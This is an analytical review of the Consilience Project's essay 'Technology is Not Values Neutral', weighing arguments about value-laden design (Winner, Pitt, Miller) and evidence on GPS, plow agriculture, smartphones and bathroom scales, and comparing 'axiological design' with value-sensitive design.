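# "Technology is Not Values Neutral": The Consilience Project's Essay on Values in Design

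## The essay and the claim that technology is neutral

The Consilience Project's 2022 essay *Technology is Not Values Neutral: Ending the Reign of Nihilistic Design* is about how technologies change what people care about. It opposes what philosophers call the value-neutrality thesis, the view that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself and that people can judge only its uses. Academic philosophers of technology now widely reject this thesis, but the philosopher Boaz Miller observes in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* that it remains common among the general public and technology developers.

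### Origin and argument

The Consilience Project is a publication of the Civilization Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies civilizational risk and social coordination. Its articles have no bylines. According to the project's *About the Project* page, the publisher attributes every article to the whole team because it believes that readers should respond to the content rather than the writer and that anonymous writers can be more truthful. The institute takes responsibility for the views expressed. The same page lists the social philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger under "Project Strategy" and Zak Stein, a specialist in psychology, philosophy and educational measurement, under "Editorial & Strategy".

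Schmachtenberger presented the project at its launch in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast whose host advises the project. Stein discussed this essay in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 067*, where he traces his interest in the subject to the historian and critic Lewis Mumford, and one of the essay's main examples, the bathroom scale, to his own earlier research on measurement. This suggests that he contributed heavily to the text, though Rutt describes it as the work of a team. The exact publication date, 26 June 2022, comes from a third party, the link-sharing site upcarta, in its *Technology is Not Values Neutral* (2022), and is consistent with Stein's interview on 25 July.

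"Technology is Not Values Neutral" argues that people make technologies to realize values, as when a plow saves labor or a smartphone makes communication easy. Once a technology spreads, its direct effects lead to further consequences, which the essay calls "second- and third-order effects". Some of these change people's habits, relationships and ideas of what is worth having. Technologies also depend on one another and develop together, in what the Consilience Project calls ecologies of technologies, so studying one device alone misses much of what happens. Most designers, it says, ignore all this because they think users supply the value. The Consilience Project calls this approach nihilistic design, and calls the psychological, cultural and ethical side effects "psychosocial externalities", by analogy with pollution. It proposes replacing this approach with axiological design, which would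 treat effects on people's values, minds and relationships as goals and constraints from the start.

### The neutrality thesis and Winner's list

The usual illustration of neutrality is a knife that one person uses to commit murder and another uses to peel an orange for someone who is starving. The knife is physically the same in both cases, so the moral difference must come from the people. Stein gives the popular version, in which a hammer can build a house or kill a man.

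The claim that technology is neutral is more defensible than its critics sometimes allow. It concerns only whether good or evil lies in a technology or in the people who use it. Someone who holds it can still think that technology has effects and that governments should restrict weapons, since a ban can rest entirely on a forecast of what people will do with a weapon. The claim is attractive because it fits the way courts assign guilt for a murder to the killer rather than the weapon.

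The Consilience Project treats the belief that tools are neutral as one of four in a "Technological Orthodoxy", a name it credits to the political theorist Langdon Winner. The other three are that humans fully understand the technologies they create, that they have their tools firmly under control, and that progress means building and perfecting large, complex systems that consume a great deal of energy and resources.

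Three of the four beliefs, all but the one about progress, appear almost word for word in Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977), in a list of notions that people once thought reliable and had come to doubt. Winner called the three "conspicuously reasonable" but gave reasons for doubting each. He argued that technical knowledge has become so specialized that most people understand very little of the machinery they depend on and are helpless when it breaks. Large systems such as freeways, weapons programs and power networks, he wrote, seem to expand by a momentum of their own. He also argued that technologies are not neutral, because they promote some ends and deny or destroy others in the area of life where people apply them. He doubted that anyone would call industrial technology neutral toward the highest ideals of medieval society.

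A defender of neutrality can answer that industry may well have destroyed medieval ideals, but this does not show that any loom or steam engine had an anti-medieval value inside it. Winner's example concerns what happened to a society after it industrialized, while the knife example concerns a single object. The Consilience Project also moves between societies and single objects.

### Three claims under one title

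The essay's title denies one thesis. In the text, its writers make three different claims:

- Designers build things with values in mind.
- An artifact's design favors some values over others.
- Widespread use of a technology changes what people value.

"Technology is Not Values Neutral" moves from claims about people's motives to claims about objects without acknowledging the change. For example, it says that people create all technologies in order to realize certain values, and concludes in the same sentence that technologies "are embedded with values from the start".

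Someone who believes technology is neutral can accept that designers have values in mind. An engineer may design a bridge for the money, for example, without making greed part of the design. The blog post *Technology Is Not Neutral* (2018) suggests that even social media platforms built to be compulsive and algorithms that repeat their programmers' prejudices could be counted as instances of neutrality. That reading makes sense because a tool that faithfully passes on its maker's aims is doing what a neutral tool should do.

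A defender of neutrality can also accept that technologies change what people value once everyone uses them, because something can change values without embodying any. After a long drought, for example, people may prize thrift and resent lawns, yet nobody supposes that the drought had values in it. The Consilience Project's own claim that the new values are often unpredictable, and often differ from those that guided the design, strengthens this reply. If nobody could have predicted the new values from the technology, it is hard to see how the technology embodied them.

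The dispute over neutrality is therefore about whether a thing's design favors some values over others. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) offers a sensible test. No critic of neutrality believes that values are literally attached to a hammer, but critics must show that the design, by itself, gives good reason to expect the effects of using the thing to align with a particular value.

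Philosophers have chosen their examples with something like this in mind. Sybren Heyndels lists the usual ones, including the gas chambers of the Holocaust, sea dikes, speed bumps and city benches with spikes to keep homeless people off. The dike is the clearest example. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, whom Miller quotes, point out that a dike's function is to protect against flooding, which can hardly be separated from the value of safety. A knife's function is easy to separate from the values it serves, because people can use its ability to cut for murder or for making dinner.

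The Consilience Project's main examples are the car, the smartphone, the bathroom scale and the plow. They mostly illustrate how widespread use of a technology changes what people value, which a defender of neutrality can concede without abandoning that position.

### Pitt's argument and Miller's reply

The philosopher Joseph Pitt has given the most thorough defense of neutrality, in Miller's judgment. Miller reconstructs it in three steps:

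1. If artifacts contain values in any non-trivial sense, it must be possible to identify those values empirically from the artifacts.
2. It is not possible to identify values empirically from artifacts.
3. Therefore artifacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt spends most of his effort on the second step. He imagines someone accusing a highway overpass of embodying racism and asks where the value appears on its blueprint. A critic might point to the clearance height, but the blueprint is full of numbers, including the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt sees no principled way to call one of them a value and the others mere measurements. He doesn't find a value in the finished bridge either, since it is made of stone and pavement.

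Pitt also asks whose values an artifact would contain. A university president may see the football stadium as a source of prestige, a player as a route to a professional career, and the students as everything good about the university. He also argues that consequences are a poor guide to an artifact's values, since low overpasses might have prompted manufacturers to sell lower, cheaper buses, and the passengers would still have got through.

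Pitt's view rests on a definition of a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, of a kind that motivates action. Miller objects that this definition may settle the dispute in advance, because it is doubtful that a material object could contain an endorsement. It also misses cases in which people value something without being motivated to act, as when someone values the beauty of mathematics but never attempts a proof. Miller instead defines a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, which leaves open whether an object can embody a value.

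Miller then attacks the first step, arguing that a value can be present even if no one can detect it. A blind person may value excellence in archery and collect mementos of great archers, yet be unable to recognize a good archer. Values in technology often work because people don't notice them. Bars that divide a city bench into single seats stop homeless people from sleeping there, and most passers-by never wonder what the bars are for.

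But Miller's most important reply is to the second step. Miller thinks that people *can* identify values in artifacts, sometimes because the designers have written them down. The design documents for one computer game that teaches girls to program, for example, name autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. For artifacts without such documents, Miller offers the Values-Principle, which says that an artifact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, if certain physical features are needed to perform that function effectively, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. In practice, this means asking why a feature is there. The bars on the bench are not needed for sitting, which suggests they are there to keep people from lying down.

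This evidence may not seem empirical, since it involves a good deal of reasoning and Pitt asked for something one could see. Miller answers that scientific observation also depends on reasoning. Without theory, J. J. Thomson's evidence for the electron is little more than a report of water drops behaving oddly near charged plates. Miller answers the puzzle of the stadium with the example of a five-dollar bill, which is money only because people share a belief that it is. It is still a fact that the bill is money, even if somebody disagrees. The example of the lower buses shows only that consequences are a fallible guide to values, and most evidence is fallible.

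Pitt uses the word "trivial" in his conclusion because he thinks technology reflects values only in the way that every human decision does. Engineers who choose between a proven way of casting a concrete ceiling and a cheaper, less certain one must weigh safety against cost, and Pitt grants that the ceiling reflects how they weighed them. Miller answers that artifacts last, whereas an opinion can die with the person who held it. The stairs and narrow platforms of the New York subway still shut out many people with disabilities, and the city would have to dig up much of the system to fix that.

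I think this reply succeeds in substance against Pitt's own version of neutrality, but few others defend that version. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* describes Pitt as "virtually alone" in reading the thesis so literally.

A better defense of neutrality is that technology involves values only when people use it. This defense doesn't require values to be visible. On this view, the Values-Principle presupposes what it should prove, because a function is "value-laden" only through the purposes of the people who want it performed.

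Miller concedes that any value in an artifact is relative to some human standard and context of use, and that a gun floating in outer space is neutral. The remaining disagreement is about what happens within a context, and there the bench is a hard case for defenders of neutrality. Its bars keep people from lying down without anyone having to use them, and whatever anyone intends today, even if city officials have forgotten why the bars are there. If a police officer moved the sleeper along every night, people would judge the officer's actions, and it would be odd to exempt bars that do the same job.

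Miller's principle, however, works best on features that serve one purpose. A knife's edge has many reasonable justifications, so the principle does not show that a knife embodies any values, and the same is true of Stein's hammer. The Consilience Project says that *all* technologies are value-laden, but Miller's argument supports that claim only for some.

Pitt also worries that people who deny neutrality will blame machines for their own choices. Miller replies that people can also avoid blame by claiming neutrality. Arms dealers say that they merely supply neutral tools, and Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, presented himself at Nuremberg as concerned only with technical matters. The Consilience Project similarly criticizes Facebook, whose attitude it paraphrases as connecting people and leaving the rest to them. Neither worry settles where values lie, since a designer and a user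 can both be responsible for the same harm.

### Winner's bridges

The overpass in Pitt's example comes from a famous story. Winner (1986), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, writes that the planner Robert Moses had the bridges over the Long Island parkways built unusually low so that buses could not pass beneath them. This would have made it hard for Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport to reach the beaches. According to Miller, Winner's inquiry began when he wondered whether there was a reason the bridges were so low.

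If the story is true, it is a nearly ideal counterexample to the claim that technology is neutral, because the drivers who pass under the bridges intend no harm, and the bridges kept having the effect Moses wanted after his death in 1981 and through decades in which American attitudes to segregation changed enormously. Winner also replied to those who think that only the surrounding social system matters. Taken literally, he wrote, their advice "suggests that technical things do not matter at all".

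But Bernward Joerges disputed the story in 1999, as did Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper, who counted the bridges among the "urban legends" of their field. Miller takes no side and treats the story as true for the sake of argument. That concession is larger than it looks, because the Values-Principle requires that a feature have no other reasonable justification, and only historical evidence can show that. If low bridges were simply cheaper, or if some regulation already kept buses off the parkways, the low clearance would have another reasonable justification and the principle would not apply.

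Even without a racist plan, the bridges might have excluded bus passengers. Miller is inclined to find values in some unplanned effects too, such as those of early color film, which captured light skin well and dark skin badly. Miller takes this as evidence of the makers' tacit judgment about which customers mattered. But this standard is looser than the Values-Principle, and applying it requires evidence about the makers as well as the film.

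Winner distinguishes between a value that belongs to a type of technology and one that belongs to particular examples of it. Even if Winner's account of the Long Island bridges is accurate, they are particular examples, and nothing about them suggests that overpasses in general are racist. The Consilience Project makes its claims about types, such as the smartphone and the plow, so the bridges give those claims only limited support. The bench is better evidence than the bridges for the narrower point that some designs favor some people over others, because it does not depend on a disputed story about one man's motives.

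### Does any technology centralize power?

The difference between types and particular examples also bears on a tension within the essay. The essay describes technology as "intrinsically value-laden" and speaks of values "inevitably encoded" wherever people and technology meet. Yet it rejects the idea that some technologies, because of their design, tend strongly to centralize or disperse political power: "But this is not true." It argues that the same technology can do either, depending on its implementation and use. Its example is the Internet, which many people expected to be decentralizing by nature. China built a relatively centralized version for political control, and in the United States a few large companies came to dominate data collection and cloud computing for profit.

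Defenders of neutrality say the same about knives. The denial is also too strong for the example, since the Internet shows at most that one technology can be used in opposite ways. Winner discusses cases that look less flexible, including the claim that nuclear power pushes a society toward authoritarian control while solar power suits a decentralized one. We would expect someone who thinks design favors some values over others to take such claims seriously, even if they turn out to be wrong.

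Saying that power is not a value would not remove the tension, because the essay lists changes in power among the main ways technology affects what people value, and names justice among the limits designers should respect. A more promising solution is to treat "implementation" as part of design. Engineers and officials make design decisions when they decide where a network's traffic passes and who may inspect it. On this reading, the Internet as a type has no fixed political tendency, but the Chinese network as built does.

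This reading makes the essay consistent but somewhat weakens its other claims. Smartphones also come in many implementations, with different apps, defaults and business models. Yet the Consilience Project says the psychological and social changes they brought were "intrinsic to the possibilities built into them from the start". If implementation decides whether the Internet concentrates power, it may also decide much of what a smartphone does to its owner's attention or friendships. The values would then belong less to smartphones in general than to the particular phones and apps that companies chose to make.

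## How technologies change what people value: the essay's examples and the evidence

Someone who thinks technology is neutral can accept that widespread use of a technology changes what people value. The claim still needs evidence, because the essay's case for a new kind of design depends on designers having such effects to plan for. The Consilience Project sets out the claim in five propositions and illustrates it with examples from the plow to the smartphone.

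### The five propositions

The first proposition is that people create technologies in pursuit of values, and the technologies then create new values and transform old ones. This can happen because a tool changes what is easy and what is scarce. When people can look up any fact on a phone, memorizing facts becomes less useful. They may then come to admire a good memory less, even though the phone's designers meant only to give them information.

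Technologies also bring other technologies with them. A car is of little use without gasoline, roads and somewhere to refuel. Rutt pointed out on The Jim Rutt Show that early motorists carried cans of gasoline on the roof, and that crossing the United States was an adventure in 1912 but much less of one by 1922, when gas stations had spread. Suburbs had clustered around rail and streetcar lines, but after the Second World War they could grow wherever there were roads. The Consilience Project argues that all this changed which places people valued, how they got food and work, and how close they stayed to family and neighbors.

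Roads and suburbs spread with the car, but the car's own contribution is harder to judge because governments also had to decide to build highways. Stein gives the car too much credit when he says there would have been no national parks without roads through them. Yellowstone became a national park in 1872, more than a decade before Karl Benz patented his car. Cars did allow far more people to visit the parks.

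According to the third proposition, technologies form a habitat, and people form habits by living in it. Humans adapt to their surroundings, most of which are now human-made. Rutt contrasts people who grew up with cars, who can set off whenever they like, with New Yorkers who have never had a driver's license and plan their days around subway lines. The two groups came to think differently about time and distance without anyone having to persuade them.

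The fourth proposition is about power, and the smartphone is the main example. At first people could easily do without a smartphone, because it did little more than an ordinary phone. As more people bought smartphones and their uses multiplied, not having one became a serious disadvantage. The Consilience Project concludes that using such a technology becomes "effectively obligatory", and that people's values change to fit the new conditions. Stein adds that early adopters gain power, which they can use to be first to adopt the next technology too.

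This mechanism complicates the essay's explanation that smartphones became so important because people highly value communication and information. If going without a phone puts people at a disadvantage, they may buy one even if they would prefer that nobody had one, so sales are a poor guide to what people value. "Technology is Not Values Neutral" also says that almost all technologies spread in this self-reinforcing way, but its example of the bathroom scale suggests otherwise, since hardly anyone loses a job or a friend for not owning one.

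The last proposition is that technologies shape attention, ideas and self-image. Someone with a chainsaw and a mill may look at a forest and see lumber. The Consilience Project also notes that Freud described the mind in terms of a steam engine, while psychologists now often compare it to a computer. It adds that selfies and photo editing have changed people's sense of what is attractive.

The essay's examples illustrate its claim that technologies change what people value, but do not test it. To do that, researchers must show that a change happened, that the technology caused it, and that the change was in what people value rather than only in what they can do.

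### GPS and the sense of direction

The Consilience Project says satellite navigation weakens people's sense of direction and makes them depend on the device to feel safe. It then asks what value a good sense of direction now has.

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 adults aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. They interviewed the drivers to estimate each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use, then had them navigate two virtual mazes without GPS. In one maze, 12 paths led away from a central platform, with landmarks such as mountains and pyramids in the background. The drivers saw the paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair led to an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. Drivers who had learned where the objects were relative to the landmarks could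 still find them, while those who had memorized a rule such as "go left when I see the pyramids" tended to choose the wrong path.

Drivers with more lifetime GPS use did worse on the first trial after the switch. The correlation was −0.22, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. They also drew poorer maps of the other maze (−0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks in it (−0.26). But GPS use had no clear relationship with how quickly the drivers learned either maze.

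These effects are small. A correlation of −0.22 means that GPS use accounts for about 5% of the variation in scores. Dahmani and Bohbot also used one-tailed confidence intervals, which test for an effect only in the expected direction. Under the more usual two-tailed test, a correlation among 50 people must reach about 0.28 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the correlations between lifetime GPS use and performance is that large.

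It is also possible that people who get lost easily use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this because lifetime GPS use had almost no correlation (0.07) with drivers' ratings of their own sense of direction. But the ratings were poor predictors of how well people navigated. Drivers who rated themselves highly learned the first maze faster but did slightly worse after the switch, and the ratings had no significant relationship with any result in the second maze. Some drivers may therefore have relied on GPS because they navigated badly, even if they didn't rate themselves badly.

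Three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on some measures, with correlations of −0.68 for one maze trial and −0.52 for map drawing. Following people over time gives better evidence about causes than comparing them once, but 13 people is a very small sample. The confidence interval for the maze correlation runs from −0.91 to −0.10, so the relationship could be anywhere from very strong to weak.

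*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 18 studies. GPS use was associated with poorer knowledge of the environment (a correlation of −0.18) and a lower self-rated sense of direction (−0.25). It had no clear relationship with wayfinding, or success in choosing and following routes (0.07, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.41). The wayfinding result is little evidence for or against lasting harm, because most of the experiments measured how well people found their way while using the device.

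All five studies that correlated people's GPS use with their knowledge of the environment found a negative relationship. But of the six experiments that compared people using GPS with people using a map, a compass, directions or nothing, two found that GPS users learned less, two found that they did better on at least one measure, and two found no difference. If GPS use were the main cause of this relationship, the experiments should agree more than they do, although a short experiment cannot reproduce the effect of years of GPS use. Miola and colleagues suggest, in remarks quoted in PsyPost's *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction*, that weaker navigators may be more likely to rely on external devices.

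Two other studies also make it less likely that GPS has a large effect on navigation skill. *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that reliance on GPS was not significantly related to how well 822 people in the United States performed in a navigation game that predicts real-world wayfinding. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* reports that healthy older drivers who used GPS more had less confidence in their sense of direction but did not navigate worse on objective tests.

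The evidence therefore supports a small correlation between GPS use and poorer spatial knowledge, but the cause is uncertain. The evidence also concerns skill and confidence, not whether people now care less about having a good sense of direction. The essay's answer to that question is a reasonable guess.

### The plow, women's work and religion

The plow is a better test because researchers have measured people's beliefs as well as their behavior. The Consilience Project says that plowing favored men because it takes upper-body strength, and that this changed ideas about "the respective value of the sexes". Ester Boserup made a similar argument in 1970. She contrasted plow farming with shifting cultivation, in which people work the soil with hoes and digging sticks. Plowing gave men an advantage, reduced the weeding that women and children usually did, and was harder to combine with childcare,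 especially when animals pulled the plow. Men came to work in the fields and women in the home, and people began to see this arrangement as natural.

Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested this argument in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*. Using records of 660 pre-industrial ethnic groups, they found that women's share of the farming was 0.88 points lower on a five-point scale in groups that used the plow. They then matched the languages people speak today to these groups to estimate what share of each country's population had ancestors who plowed.

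Women's participation in the labor force was 12.4 percentage points lower in countries where everyone had ancestors who used the plow than in countries where nobody did. This estimate covers 165 countries and adjusts for income and for historical conditions such as climate and political development. An increase of one standard deviation in plow ancestry was associated with participation 5.85 points lower, against an average rate of about 51%.

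Societies that already favored men might have been quicker to adopt the plow. Alesina and colleagues therefore predicted which societies would plow from how well their soil and climate suited different cereals, since attitudes to women cannot have determined either. Plowing helps much more with wheat, barley and rye, which require farmers to prepare large areas quickly, than with sorghum and millet. The researchers then used these predictions to estimate the plow's effect on gender roles. The results agreed with the simpler comparison, though the method assumes that the suitability of the land affected gender roles only through the plow.

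The researchers also studied the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. People who grow up in the same country share its laws and job market, so differences between them are more likely to come from what their families passed on. The children whose ancestors came from plowing societies had less equal beliefs about gender, and the women among them were less likely to work outside the home. Unlike the research on GPS, this study provides evidence of a change in values.

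The main challenge is that neighboring countries resemble each other in many ways. This means that 165 countries are not 165 independent cases, and a historical cause can seem important because it has a similar geographic pattern to the outcome. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three checks for this problem to 25 studies that trace modern conditions to the distant past. The effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) later proposed another test, which replaces the supposed cause with random spatial patterns.

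Kelly's work gives reason for caution about the plow example, because plow ancestry varies little within Europe or within sub-Saharan Africa. Alesina and colleagues acknowledge this, and found similar results when they compared districts within countries and ethnic groups within districts.

Vu (2025), in *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality*, repeated the comparison between countries with a model that allows for similarities between neighboring countries, and still found the relationship. Vu also found that plow ancestry was not significantly related to men's participation in the labor force, as one would expect if the plow affects gender roles rather than employment in general. Baiardi and Naghi (2024), in *The effect of plough agriculture on gender roles*, used machine learning to allow for more complicated relationships and found an even larger negative effect on women's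 participation.

The findings about immigrants' children are less certain, because the estimates became much less precise when Vu accounted for how unstable the climate had been for people's ancestors. This weakens the part of the study that best separates the effects of inherited beliefs from those of laws and institutions.

The plow's effect on gender roles is the best supported of the essay's examples, but it is modest. Plow ancestry accounts for 6% of the variation between countries in women's labor force participation, according to a passage of the original study that Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2024) reproduces. Plow ancestry also cannot explain the differences within Western Europe, where nearly everyone's ancestors plowed.

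Boserup's argument concerns where women should work, a narrower question than how much a society values them. *Traditional Agricultural Practices and the Sex Ratio Today* comes closer to the essay's claim. It reports that descendants of societies that used the plow have higher ratios of males to females, and attributes this to sex-selective abortion, infanticide, or girls having less access to family resources.

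The Consilience Project goes much further, arguing that plowing with animals moved religion from animism, the belief in spirits throughout nature, toward belief in a god above nature. It reasons that people would find it hard to worship an animal they must beat all day. It adds that the resulting belief in human control over nature laid the foundations for the mindset that led to the industrial revolution.

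This is historical conjecture, and there are obvious counterexamples. Hindus in India have revered cattle for many centuries while farmers plowed with oxen, and the ancient Egyptians, who also plowed with cattle, worshipped the Apis bull. A broader comparison of religions would have to account for the denser settlements and more complex governments that plowing societies also tended to have, either of which might have affected religion. Alesina and colleagues could use the land to separate the plow's effect from such influences, but the essay has no comparable evidence for religion.

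### Social media and the bathroom scale

"Technology is Not Values Neutral" claims that heavy social media users feel more isolated than lighter users and value human relationships less. As stated, this is only a correlation. Social media may isolate people, but isolated people may also spend more time on social media, and something else, such as moving to a new city, may cause both.

Researchers can separate these explanations by paying a random selection of users to deactivate their accounts and comparing them with users who stay. But the essay's own account of power implies a limit to this experiment, because someone who leaves a platform while their friends remain may miss invitations and news, which would not happen if everyone left together. The experiment would measure the effect of leaving on individuals, so it could not directly test the essay's claim about how a platform affects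 a society that has adopted it. Researchers would also have to ask how much people value their relationships, since someone can feel lonely because they value friendship highly.

The Consilience Project argues that the bathroom scale let people care about body weight in a new way by giving them an exact number in private every morning. It says that people now value weight far beyond its use in diagnosis, and reports a "clear correlation" between the availability of scales and increases in anorexia. Stein later said on The Jim Rutt Show that the relationship is strong but not causal, because some societies have bathroom scales and less anorexia than the United States.

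Stein's reason doesn't quite support that conclusion. The societies Stein mentions show only that scales aren't enough by themselves to produce high rates of anorexia. Scales could still contribute where people already admire thinness, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though many smokers never get it. But the correlation doesn't show that scales do contribute. As Stein says, industries selling weight loss, diet pills and fashion grew up around the scale, and any of these might have had its own effect. Even among individuals, frequent weighing could be a symptom of anorexia rather than a cause.

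The essay also lists body mass index among the better measures of health, alongside blood pressure, blood chemistry and cardiovascular capacity. The contrast with weight is odd, because the index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters. Someone who weighs 80 kg and is 1.80 m tall has an index of about 24.7, just inside the normal range, which ends at 25. Someone of the same weight who is 1.60 m tall has an index of about 31.3, above the usual obesity threshold of 30.

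Body mass index is therefore better than weight for comparing people of different heights. But an adult's height hardly changes, so for someone tracking their own health, the two numbers rise and fall together, and both require a scale. Switching to body mass index would do little to help someone obsessed with their weight. Blood pressure is a better example of the essay's point because it measures something other than weight.

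Stein sees the same pattern in standardized tests and gross domestic product, where people come to treat a convenient number as a measure of education or prosperity as a whole. This plausibly explains how measuring something can change how much people value it, and the explanation does not depend on the link with anorexia.

### Technological determinism

The Consilience Project rejects technological determinism, the view that technology develops according to its own logic and determines how society and its values will develop. It says that technologies and value systems develop together and that "neither determines the other". Critics could still object that the essay is determinist, because it says that technologies "encode practices and values into the societies that adopt them" and calls a change in how people value meeting face to face an "inevitable result" of communication at a distance.

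The evidence fits this reply better than it fits determinism. If the plow had determined gender roles, it would account for far more than 6% of the variation in women's work. Vu also found signs that the plow's influence on beliefs faded more among people whose ancestors lived through unstable climates, perhaps because old customs were less useful when conditions kept changing. Alesina and colleagues suggest that laws and industries can preserve a belief long after the work that produced it has disappeared. In their account, the plow made one division of labor more likely, and people then built institutions around it.

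The reply makes the claim harder to test, however. If technologies and values shape each other and neither determines the other, almost any history will fit. The claim becomes testable only when someone specifies which change a technology makes more likely, and under what conditions. Boserup did this for the plow, which is why economists could check her argument. "Technology is Not Values Neutral" seldom does this, and it says that many of the changes are impossible to predict.

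"Technology is Not Values Neutral" comes closest to determinism in its account of the smartphone, where it argues that people have to adopt a technology once enough others have. It also argues that any group that opts out of new technologies loses power. But this pressure comes from other people's choices, so a group can sometimes reduce it by choosing together. Amish churches, for example, decide as communities which technologies to allow, and a family without a car is at much less of a disadvantage when its neighbors have no cars either.

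## Nihilistic design, the proposed alternative and readers' responses

Amish churches judge a technology before their members adopt it. The Consilience Project wants designers to make a similar judgment earlier, while they can still change the product. It believes most designers now make no such judgment, and explains how this came about by distinguishing four approaches to design.

### The four approaches

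Each approach rests on a different assumption about value:

| Approach | Assumption about value | What designers do |
|---|---|---|
| Naively optimistic | Technology brings good values with it | Build more of it |
| Luddite | Technology brings bad values with it | Undo it or hold it back |
| Nihilistic | Value comes only from users and their society | Make the product work and leave the rest to users |
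| Axiological | Every technology carries values, for better or worse | Plan for its effects on minds and relationships |

"Technology is Not Values Neutral" arranges these categories as a rough history in which early modern inventors were naive optimists, luddites reacted against them, and nihilistic design arose as science gained power. It adds that the categories overlap and are not "empirically grounded sociological constructs".

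That caveat fits poorly with their claim that nihilistic design dominates most innovation today. The claim concerns what designers believe and do, but the writers describe no survey or study of designers to support it.

The essay argues against luddite design on the grounds that groups which opt out lose power. This argument is also weaker than it looks, because losing power doesn't make luddites wrong about what machines do to people. The same objection applies to axiological design, since a company that gives up a profitable feature for its users' sake may lose to a rival that keeps it.

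### Facebook and the word "nihilistic"

The Consilience Project's *Ending Nihilistic Design*, a page introducing Stein's interview with Rutt, describes Facebook as "a case study in nihilistic design". The obvious objection is that Facebook did have values, since a company that pursues growth or revenue values something. On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt said that before Facebook went public it cared most about growth and engagement. It measured growth by how many people had used the site in the past 30 days, and engagement by how long they spent there each day. Stein thought that revenue had become the main aim.

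Rutt also believes that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, sincerely thought connecting people was good in itself. This would make early Facebook naively optimistic by the essay's definition.

Stein agreed that nobody can act without values. He used "nihilistic" to describe designers who have not worked out firm principles and so fall back on aims that their society never asks them to defend, such as profit. He added that the project chose the word to provoke people in technology who believe they have strong values, hoping they would discuss those values more seriously.

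This complaint is reasonable, but it differs from the essay's definition of nihilistic design as design that "ignores or down-plays value" where people and technology meet. A founder could think hard about growth, defend it with arguments and still build the same product, leaving its users no better off.

Stein's description of how a platform can hold people's attention fits the essay's definition even less well. One of his examples is holding back "likes" until a user is about to leave. Designers who do this pay close attention to users' minds, but they wrongly treat the effects on users as a means of keeping them on the site, and never as a reason to build something else.

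The essay's explanation of where this attitude came from is also doubtful. The Consilience Project attributes nihilistic design to postmodernism, by which it means skepticism about universal values. But postmodernism became influential only in the last decades of the twentieth century, and the Project says the neutral view of technology has been dominant for nearly a century. It does trace the idea back to scientific materialism, and says that postmodernism took it to its extreme.

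Even so, people can believe that tools are neutral without being relativists. Someone who says that the murderer did wrong and the knife did not is making a firm moral judgment that a thorough relativist would hesitate to make.

Money is a simpler explanation than nihilism. Stein's account of Facebook relies on investors who wanted returns and advertisers who paid for attention, and the essay attributes today's digital environment largely to near-term market forces. If that is right, persuading designers that some values are universal would change little as long as the same products remained the most profitable.

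### What axiological design asks for

Axiology is the philosophical study of value. The Consilience Project wants designers to put ethics before engineering, asking what a product will do to people before asking how to build it. It also wants them to study ecologies of technologies rather than single devices. Stein's example is an app for a phone that people also use as an alarm clock and keep beside the bed. The app's designer should think about what it means to have the app there at night, as well as what happens when someone opens it.

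Cloud computing is an example of how a wider view can change a designer's judgment. In principle it gives everyone access to a supercomputer, but the writers argue that in practice most people use it to store photos and music, while governments and large companies can use it for mass surveillance. A designer who considered only the individual customer would see a service that empowers everybody.

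Finally, the writers want technologies to respect human limits "such as sanity, dignity, and justice". They don't explain what each limit rules out or what to do when two of them conflict. For example, an app that locks itself after an hour might protect its users' peace of mind, but some adults would find it demeaning.

The essay acknowledges value-sensitive design as one of several earlier approaches with similar aims. Researchers have been developing it since the mid-1990s and have applied it to technologies including web browsers and implantable medical devices. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes 14 methods. Designers analyze the values at stake, study the people affected, and examine how technical features support or obstruct those values. They combine these three kinds of investigation and repeat them as the work proceeds.

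If a company wanted to make an app that shows parents where their teenager is, its designers would first list the direct stakeholders, who use the app, and the indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. The teenager's friends are indirect stakeholders, because the app may reveal where they are too. In interviews, the designers might then learn that parents care most about safety and teenagers about privacy. A method called "value dams and flows" would help them identify features that some people strongly oppose and features that many people welcome. They might decide to reveal the teenager's location only in an emergency.

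Designers practicing axiological design would also ask what happens once most families have the app. Parents who once found tracking intrusive might come to think parents who don't track are careless, and teenagers might stop expecting to go anywhere unobserved. Interviews before the release could not record these attitudes, because the app would not yet have produced them. This attention to future values is the essay's most useful contribution.

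However, the essay mostly contributes a change of emphasis. Friedman and colleagues also hold that people and technologies shape each other, and they use "technology" to cover tools, infrastructure and the connections between them. One of their methods deals with how technology and social structure develop together. Another, the value scenario, helps designers imagine "systemic impacts over time", according to *About VSD*, a page on the VSD website. The 2022 essay offers no comparable methods, no worked example of axiological design, and no way to tell whether a designer has succeeded at it.

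### Whose values?

Neither approach has settled whose values should guide a design. Shilton's (2018) review of 30 years of research, *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction*, lists this question among the field's continuing controversies.

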